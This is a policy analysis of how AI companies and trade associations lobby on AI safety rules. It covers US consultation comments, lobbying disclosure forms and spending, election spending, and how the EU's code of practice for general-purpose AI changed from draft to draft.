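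Google asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models", according to Carvão and colleagues. BSA asked more broadly for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance" and complained about the prospect of separate rules from every agency and all 50 states. One would expect a broader request from an association whose members sell many kinds of software. Carvão and colleagues attribute requests for preemption to OpenAI, Google, Meta and several associations, but not to Anthropic.

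On these three matters, OpenAI differed more from Anthropic than from BSA. Carvão and colleagues reach a similar view of the associations as a whole. They think associations mostly reflect established technology companies and are less hostile to regulation than venture capital firms. But this conclusion depends on how they sorted the filings. They grouped the National Venture Capital Association, itself a trade association, with the venture capital firms. It joined two of those firms in opposing federal safety proposals and state requirements to assess the impact of algorithms. Counting it as an association would make associations look more opposed to regulation.

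The statistical analysis of the full set of comments cannot be used to compare trade associations with companies. The researchers had a language model sort the commenters into big technology companies, small ones and civil society, and told it to put every trade association in civil society. This put the US Chamber of Commerce in the same category as thousands of private citizens and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

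The request also influenced the answers. According to the NITRD page, the White House wanted a plan to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". A company that wanted its ideas considered had good reason to describe them as voluntary or, as Anthropic did, to present safety testing as national security. The European questionnaire asked respondents to rate mandatory requirements, and the ratings were high. The same company could sincerely give both answers, so one consultation is a poor guide to how strict a rule it would accept.

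Some companies also commented both on their own and through an association. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each filed a response, and all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which filed its own the day after OpenAI. The *FMF Response* (2025) describes the Forum's work as developing "industry best practices". Counting each comment as an independent opinion therefore counts these companies more than once.

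### Do comments change rules?

American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Early research found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues summarise, used more data and found otherwise. The number and content of comments both influenced agencies, and well-resourced groups, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules than others did.

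Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that this influence is weaker than it appears. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, and Tran and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge objections to create a record that will stand up in court, then proceed as planned.

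Both findings can be true, because businesses may fail most of the time and still succeed more often than anyone else. But given Love's result, an agency's citation of an association's comment is poor evidence that the association got its way. The result also suggests that legal citations in comments may oblige the agency to write a careful reply without changing the rule. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. Associations had no clear advantage over companies in citing research.

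The link between comments and rules is almost untested for AI. Many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the requests. The Action Plan was not a binding rule either, but companies could claim credit for its contents. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its own submission. It welcomed the plan's commitment to faster permits for data centres and energy; Amazon had also asked for fewer obstacles to permits. Anthropic added that the country still needed standards for transparency in AI development. The plan therefore supported faster permits, which other companies also wanted, but did not include the safety measure Anthropic wanted, which would bind developers.

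### What a decisive study would record

A better study would analyze individual requests instead of whole comments. For each safety provision, researchers would record what every company and association asked for, and whether the request would weaken or strengthen the draft. They would then match each association to its members at the time and compare the requests with the final text.

If a hypothetical draft gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, researchers could score changes to that deadline from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger).

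| Speaker or text | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Company P, a member of the association | 72 hours | 0 |
| Company Q, also a member | No comment | Missing |
| The association | 15 days | −1 |
| Final rule | 10 days | −1 |

Here the association asked for a weaker rule than P did, and the final text moved in the association's direction. That doesn't show that the association weakened its members' position, because Q may have wanted 30 days without saying so, in which case the association moderated Q's demand. With several hundred provisions, though, researchers could calculate the average difference between an association's requests and those of its members. Where the two disagreed, they could also count how often the final text moved towards each. They would need to record which provisions each company or association didn't comment on as carefully as the requests it made.

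The coders should not know who wrote each request, because those who expect associations to be obstructive can easily read their requests that way. A language model could do much of the coding, but the researchers would have to check its scores against careful human readings. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's results show why getting the same scores from a second run is not enough. The study would also have to include requests from outside industry. Figures on lobbying spending could help separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the money behind it.

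Such a study would work much better on a bill or code published in several versions, like the EU's code of practice, than on a request for general ideas, like the one for the Action Plan. Membership records might be the hardest data to collect, since not every association publishes a full list.

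## What do lobbying disclosures show, and what do they leave out?

Lobbying disclosures cover a lot of contact that consultations don't, including private meetings about bills. They show who paid for lobbying, roughly how much they spent and which subjects they raised. But neither American nor EU rules require a company or association to disclose what it asked for, so the filings alone rarely show whether it wanted a safety provision weakened or strengthened.

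### What lobbyists must file

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires three kinds of report, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026). The first is a registration. A lobbying firm must register each client from which it expects to earn more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The second is a quarterly report on spending, issues, lobbyists and the public bodies they contacted. This report must include bill numbers where possible, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Reports by registered lobbyists*. The third, due twice a year, covers political contributions.

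The law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who visits a few senators each year will usually fall outside this definition.

The information organisations report seems fairly reliable. From a sample of 101 quarterly reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the money they reported in 94 per cent of cases and all the subject areas in 87 per cent. But the law does not require GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, or to check whether the reports cover all lobbying.

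EU lobbying disclosures are less precise than American ones about money but more informative about memberships and meetings. Lobbyists must join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners and many senior officials, and they update their entries once a year. A company gives its lobbying costs as a range, lists the EU laws and policies it tries to influence, and names the associations it belongs to. The European Commission publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. A researcher could learn that a company met a commissioner about the AI Act, but not which clause it wanted changed.

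### Two filings, line by line

Anthropic and TechNet filed their lobbying reports for April to June on 20 July 2026. Anthropic is a member of TechNet, so the two reports cover Anthropic's lobbying in its own name and through an association. The table draws on Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) and TechNet's *Lobbying Report* (2026). The amounts are from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

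| Line of the form | Anthropic | TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Expenses | $1.97 million | $440,000 |
| 15. General subjects | Seven, including computing, defence, energy and health | Eight, including computing, trade, copyright and transport |
| 16. Specific issues | Twelve numbered bills, and phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" | One numbered bill, and phrases such as "AI innovation and the economy" |
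| 17. Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House, Commerce and Treasury | House, Senate, White House and seven others |
| 18. Lobbyists | Seven | Four |

Line 13 of the quarterly disclosure form gives a single total for lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers don't have to divide it among the subjects listed on line 15. Line 14 records the accounting method. Anthropic's *1st Quarter* report (2026) used the lobbying law's definitions, but filers may instead use definitions from tax law, which also cover some state lobbying. Two organisations that do the same work can therefore report different totals.

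Line 16 of the disclosure form is the most useful one for studying safety rules, and Anthropic filled it in much more fully than TechNet. Even so, the line shows which topics a filer lobbied on, not what it requested. TechNet's own account of its 2026 lobbying day describes executives urging members of Congress to adopt an AI framework that "includes preemption", but the word "preemption" does not appear in its second-quarter report. TechNet may have complied fully with the law, because filers don't have to state their positions on the form and visiting executives seldom count as lobbyists.

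Line 17 lists the institutions that lobbyists contacted, but not the dates or the officials' names. On line 18, new lobbyists must list certain previous government jobs. Anthropic's first-quarter report, for example, shows that one of its new lobbyists was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

ITI's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) and Anthropic's both list S.1705, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills over which Anthropic left ITI in September. Someone who read only the two filings could easily take ITI and Anthropic for allies on the bill.

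Some important proposals don't appear in the disclosures. On 4 June two members of Congress published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require outside safety audits of large developers. None of the three reports names it, although ITI publicly praised the draft soon after its release. Discussion drafts have no bill number, and filers can report lobbying on them under a phrase such as "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence".

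### What they spent

Anthropic's 2025 figure in the table below is the sum of the amounts in its quarterly filings, as LegiList records them. The other figures are Issue One's totals from federal filings. Tech Oversight republished the totals for the first quarter of 2026. Raw Story republished the 2025 totals for Alphabet and Microsoft, and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* republished the 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI. Issue One's analysis gives only second-quarter amounts for the two associations.

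| Organisation | 2025, full year ($ million) | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | Just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| TechNet | – | – | 0.44 |
| NetChoice | – | – | 0.06 |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's spending was high but roughly steady, and it spent another $5.9 million from July to September, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

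TechNet spent less than a tenth as much as Meta in the second quarter, but that gap is a poor measure of their relative influence. An association's letter costs little to send, and its members' own lobbyists can repeat the message. Another association, the US Chamber of Commerce, regularly spends more on federal lobbying than any technology company, though AI is a small part of its work.

Companies also share lobbyists without forming an association. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

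### Why the totals mislead

The totals cover every subject, not just AI. ITI's report lists 14 subject areas, including tax, immigration and commercial space, and nobody outside ITI can tell how much of the money went to AI safety. Estimates of AI lobbying as a whole have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but it included anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. Someone who lobbied only for faster data centre permits would count the same as someone who lobbied on outside testing of frontier models.

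Lobbying totals can also count membership dues twice. Members must report the part of their dues that pays for an association's lobbying, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010). If a company pays $1 million in dues to an association that spends 30 per cent of its dues on lobbying, the company reports $300,000, and the association reports the same $300,000 when it spends the money. This probably has little effect on Issue One's combined figure of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, because the two associations Issue One names spent only about $500,000 in the second quarter.

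The dues cause a more basic problem for comparing companies with associations. Meta's $6 million may include payments to associations, and the filings don't separate these from what Meta spent on lobbying in its own name.

Money can also be counted twice when companies hire outside lobbying firms. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, for example, registered separately as a lobbyist for Anthropic, but a company's own total should already include what it pays such firms. Double counting might explain why published totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia differ. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that the three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put their third-quarter total at nearly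 $6 million. The Project On Government Oversight's figures also imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million.

Google's total also differs by source. Issue One's figures for Alphabet add up to $9.4 million for the first half of 2026. The Financial Times gave about $6.5 million for Google, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The larger figure may include other Alphabet companies, such as the driverless-car business Waymo.

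Even an accurate total for an association's lobbying would not show which members paid for it. Registrants must name an affiliated organisation only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. A member that pays large dues but leaves those tasks to the association's staff need not be named. Members' shares of an association's budget are seldom public either.

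### Elections, travel and the states

Federal lobbying reports don't cover companies' lobbying of state governments. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reported in May that OpenAI was increasingly lobbying state legislatures to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept. OpenAI's modest federal spending may therefore understate how much it lobbies on AI safety laws.

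Election spending is much larger than the lobbying totals. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate it with candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, while advocacy non-profits generally don't have to name theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million, more than ten times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. The super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz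 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that groups affiliated with Anthropic backed Alex Bores with $10 million in a New York congressional primary. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost. Some lawmakers accused Anthropic of using safety rules to shut out competitors.

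Leading the Future spends money pooled from several donors. Public First is also a separate group, though Anthropic has been a major funder. Meta has funded super PACs of its own, and Anthropic has its own conventional committee, AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund AnthroPAC voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year. Executives can also give as individuals. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but this should not be counted as OpenAI's money.

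Election spending shows a general direction, since the groups spending the money say openly whether they want more regulation or less. It doesn't show that acting together makes companies hostile to regulation, because the donors who chose to fund Leading the Future already wanted lighter rules. A donor's support for "AI safety" also doesn't show their position on a particular threshold or reporting deadline.

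Funded travel gives companies time with the people who draft the laws. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit arm of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), published by the news site Sludge, reports that the aides met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

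The trip was effectively collective lobbying, although individual companies did much of the talking. Ethics rules require congressional staff to disclose such trips, so the public can learn who paid and who went. But ITI's quarterly lobbying report would not list the trip as a separate item.

The draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act came out four days after the aides returned. It would stop states from adopting new AI regulations for three years, which suited ITI. But it would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, whereas Shaw describes ITI and its members as lobbying for voluntary standards. Most of the 269-page draft was very likely written before the trip. The trip may have helped ITI build relationships or shape later drafts, but the timing is poor evidence that it changed this one.

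### The missing disclosure

Lobbying disclosures can show that an organisation lobbied in a given quarter and often which bills it worked on. They can help rule out an explanation for an amendment, for example if an association first reported working on the bill after the amendment was made. They cannot show whether a company or association weakened a provision, because that requires knowing both what it asked for and how the text changed.

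The most useful addition would be a report of each provision that a filer tried to influence, with any wording it proposed to officials and the date. Iowa and Colorado already collect lobbyists' positions on bills, but a company can support a bill while asking for its audit clause to become voluntary. Researchers could compare the proposed wording with successive drafts.

Associations would also have to name the members that objected and those that paid more than a set share of the lobbying budget. Otherwise the new rule could make the problem worse by giving companies another reason to have their associations make unpopular requests for them.

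The extra paperwork would burden organisations, especially small ones. However, 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question found the present quarterly reports very or somewhat easy to complete, and most of them presumably already have the proposed wording on file. Lawmakers might also object that private negotiation helps them reach compromises. Publishing the wording only after a bill passes or fails would address much of that objection.

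## Who changed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Public records on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain some of the evidence that American lobbying disclosures lack. The code's drafters released three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, so outsiders can see what changed. Germany's lobbying register also publishes papers that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. The entries for Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) and Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) list six papers each, with dates and recipients. The drafters weakened some safety provisions in ways the companies had requested. Companies and trade associations also opposed compulsory outside evaluation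 of the most advanced models, but the drafters kept it.

### From the AI Act to a code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, banning some and setting stricter rules for others. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators argued over whether to regulate the underlying models too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, drew on internal documents and lobbying data from that argument in *Byte by byte* (2023). It concluded that big technology companies had disproportionate access and had "largely succeeded" in keeping out requirements for these models.

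That verdict was premature, since the final negotiations took place a month later. The Act does require providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale harms such models could cause. But it leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, so much of the argument moved from the legislature to the drafting of that code. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) point out that no EU law sets out how to draft such a code, so the Commission had wide discretion.

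### Access to the drafters

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 experts to chair four working groups, three of them on systemic risk. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The chairs wrote the drafts, with legal advice from the AI Office. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they say the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests. They received 427 submissions before publishing the first draft and another 354 on it.

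About 1,000 participants could give feedback, but the chairs also held separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl investigated these workshops through insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, came out on 30 April 2025. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were from the United States, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

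Other participants, including representatives of European businesses, could not attend these workshops. Insiders said these participants never received the minutes that the organisers had promised. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them. A frontier developer could therefore tell the chairs in person why a measure would not work, while its trade association had the same formal access as a human rights group.

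Associations could still lobby national governments, whose representatives on the EU's AI Board would have to approve the code. BusinessEurope, a general business federation, sent a paper to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI, much as Microsoft and Google sent theirs to German ministries.

Google was also unhappy with the process, and told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, with a few dozen taking part alongside hundreds of other organisations, but this mattered less because they had their own meetings with the drafters.

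Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His account is hard to reconcile with the chairs' own statement, which lists the provider workshops separately from the working group meetings. The Commission could have defended itself better by citing the AI Act, which gives providers a larger role in the drafting than other participants.

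Access apparently became more unequal near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in a June opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director. Experts from the working groups likewise told Torchio and Goodgeri that the Commission became much less open around the third draft. The public saw no further draft between March and July, so a company with the current text could comment on changes that its own association had not seen.

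The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A slanted summary could have influenced the chairs, but the investigation did not identify any provision that changed because of one.

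### Three provisions, four texts

The table tracks the list of systemic risks, external evaluation and a reporting duty called an adequacy assessment. It draws on Torchio and Goodgeri's comparison of the four texts, the headings of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the second draft, and descriptions from lobbying papers and civil society groups.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
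|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | Six named risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination | A compulsory list and an optional one | Four compulsory risks; discrimination optional | Four named risks, plus a duty to look for others |
| External evaluation | Independent expert assessments | External assessments, with wide access for evaluators | Compulsory before and after release | Compulsory for new models, unless "similarly safe" to one that already complies |
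| Adequacy assessments | Included | Every six months | For each model, four weeks after notifying the AI Office | Removed |

The first draft listed discrimination as a systemic risk only if it was both large-scale and illegal. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, thought both conditions too narrow and asked the drafters to broaden the entry. Instead, the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, this happened in the third draft, which left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodgeri say it happened in the second draft. The third is more likely, because Google and Microsoft lobbied for the change after reading the second.

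*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final safety and security chapter, keeps the same four named risks and drops the optional list. Companies must now analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents or damage to mental health, are systemic. That analysis includes fundamental rights, but discrimination has no separate entry. In scope, the final text is therefore weaker than the first draft on discrimination but stronger than the third draft on risks outside the four.

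The provision on external evaluation changed least. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the final duty, which gives external evaluators free access to a company's most capable model versions. They accept that the exception for "similarly safe" models may cause concern, but expect companies to want their new models to look different from the old ones, which would make external evaluation the norm. That seems optimistic, because a company can tell customers that a model is much better while telling the regulator that it is no more dangerous. The code still makes external evaluation a normal duty, whereas the AI Act mentions it only as an option.

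In an adequacy assessment, a company judges whether its safety measures are good enough. The third draft required one for each model, covering its expected capabilities, its possible risks and the company's plans for dealing with them. The assessment was due four weeks after the company notified the AI Office of the model, so many would have arrived before training ended. The final text dropped this requirement, and a company owes the AI Office its full report only when it releases the model. The change clearly weakened the code on timing and also removed a separate duty.

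The change may still have been reasonable. Microsoft argued that such early assessments would be incomplete and misleading, because the most useful tests come after training. Torchio and Goodgeri reply that regulators may now discover a dangerous capability too late. An early forecast would probably have been rough, but it would have reached the AI Office while the company could still change its plans.

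The final text also lost its whistleblower protections, according to Torchio and Goodgeri. It kept deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a duty to publish summaries of safety documents. The last of the five tests, penalties, offers little to compare because fines come from the AI Act, not the code.

Even after these changes, the code is stricter than the Act in places. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

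### The same words from Google and Microsoft

The campaign groups' most striking evidence concerns discrimination. In confidential papers to EU governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft then made it optional, requiring a company to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

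Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated their positions in detail. The companies very probably worked from a shared text, which could have come from one of them, a consultant or an association. In any of these cases, the two papers look like individual lobbying but were at least partly collective. An official who received both might well have counted them as independent opinions. Attributing a paper is therefore less simple than the name at the top suggests.

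It is harder to show that the papers caused the change. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the new list appeared to follow from a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk must result from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that definition poorly because less advanced models can discriminate too. The chairs could have reached this reading on their own or taken it from someone else.

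Lawyers and politicians disagreed about what the Act required. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament objected to the third draft in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which told the commissioner responsible that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the agreed law through a code. In April, Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the code risked going beyond the Act.

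The American government also pressed the Commission. In late April 2025, the Commission confirmed that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the code. The letter came too late to affect the third draft, but it could have affected the final text.

### Detailed papers and joint letters

On 8 April 2025, nine days after the deadline for written comments on the third draft, Microsoft sent the German economy ministry its five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper lists measures by number and suggests an amendment for each. One amendment would have made reporting near misses voluntary, limiting the duty to report to confirmed serious incidents. Another would have removed the suggested qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD.

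Google's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the finance ministry in February, is less precise. It objects that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks, but cites no measure numbers. Google's one-page *AI Act Code of Practice*, for members of the German parliament, argues instead that mandatory third-party assessments at every step of development contradict the Act's risk-based approach.

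The associations' joint letters were even vaguer. In April, 15 digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained of heavy reporting obligations, but did not name a specific measure. Ten associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe and ITI, followed in May with *Putting Simplification into Action*. They objected to "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments" and to complex reporting, but proposed no replacement text.

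Trade associations can also make precise requests. The German internet association eco, which has about 1,000 members, was nearly as precise as Microsoft. Its seven-page *Position Paper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025) cites individual measures and also objects to the PhD requirement. An association with its own policy staff, writing alone, does not need the vague language that fifteen associations may need to agree on a letter.

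| Provision in the third draft | Microsoft, April | eco, March | Ten associations, May | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory external assessment | Make it optional | Make it optional | Objected | Still compulsory, with an exception |
| Adequacy assessment for each model | Delete it | Extend the deadline | Objected to complex reporting in general | Deleted |
| Harmful manipulation as a named risk | Make it optional | Define it more narrowly and address it mainly in finished AI systems | Did not mention it | Still a named risk |

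The company wanted to weaken adequacy assessments more than the association, eco, did. This counts against the assumption that associations always push for weaker rules than individual companies do, though two papers are limited evidence. Most of eco's members do not train frontier models, so they had little reason to oppose a duty that would never apply to them.

The deletion matches Microsoft's request most closely. In a February paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft had also asked for the six-monthly version to be removed. But other providers may have asked for the same thing in the workshops, so Microsoft may not be solely responsible.

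On external assessment, Microsoft and eco relied on Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows internal or external testing. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. Two months earlier, Microsoft had told the German economy ministry that the code's copyright rules should not treat recitals as enforceable obligations. CDT also relied on a recital to argue that discrimination was a systemic risk, so each side seems to have treated recitals as authoritative when they supported its position.

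The code kept outside assessment although companies and trade associations opposed it. One reason may be that they cared more about copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright, which BusinessEurope called the "make or break" chapter. The third draft softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". If companies saved their strongest pressure for copyright, the survival of outside assessment is weak evidence that the drafters could resist the industry on the issues it cared about most.

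Not all model providers wanted fewer requirements. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models and attended the provider workshops, welcomed parts of the third draft but regretted its weaker transparency requirements. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) described these as a concern for smaller organisations. A joint industry letter calling for a simpler code would not have shown this difference.

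### Only companies can refuse to sign

Individual companies had leverage that trade associations lacked, because only providers could sign the code, and a voluntary code that the main developers ignored would have embarrassed the Commission. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati also thought that officials had judged success by signatures, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

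Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and in February 2025 its top lobbyist said openly that the company would not sign without significant changes. That statement looks more like bargaining than a final decision, although Nemitz and Oueslati describe it as a refusal made months before the text was final. A day after the code was published in July, Meta had still not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI were also studying the text.

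Later in July, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign. He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies and associations had made the second complaint throughout the drafting, but Meta's decision not to sign was unusual.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the same safety provisions as the full signatories but must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

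CCIA's response shows how poorly an association's statement can predict what its members will do. On the day of publication, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as an example, and said that signatories would be at a disadvantage against companies that didn't sign. Its members Amazon and Google signed anyway, while Meta, another member, refused. The statement was closest to the position of the least willing of the three, as the lowest-common-denominator argument predicts. But Amazon and Google may have agreed with all of it and still signed for the legal certainty.

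Associations could also pass on the threat without saying who was making it. In their May letter, the ten associations warned that an unchanged code would "deter participation". Officials could not tell from the letter whether one company was thinking of refusing or all of them were.

The leverage was limited because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could have given the code general validity without any signatures. The AI Office also made signing more attractive by softening the penalties in practice, without changing the code's text. It announced a one-year grace period for signatories that released new models after 2 August 2025, and promised to be more lenient when considering fines.

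Signatories have since gained another advantage by setting up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to agree on how to apply the code consistently. Much can depend on how the code is applied, for example on when a new model counts as "similarly safe". The Taskforce lets signatories discuss such questions regularly with the regulator, and signing a letter of complaint does not give Meta or a trade association the same access.

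### The AI Act after the code

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, when the grace period ended. A review of the code is due by 2027. Torchio and Goodgeri want the review to restore the whistleblower protections and require interim safety reports before release, which would recover part of what the adequacy assessments would have provided.

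Meanwhile, the Act itself has changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's AI and data protection laws. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI changes on 29 June 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties on high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay dilutes these duties, which cover uses of AI in areas such as education and the justice system, not the model-level risks in the code.

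The ten associations had asked for timelines that gave companies "sufficient time to comply", and CCIA repeated the request in July 2025, although both were mainly discussing the code and related guidance. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also not ready, which was a practical reason for delay. After press reports of a possible pause, it emerged in May 2025 that the Commission had considered one only if there were problems with the standards, according to Torchio and Goodgeri.

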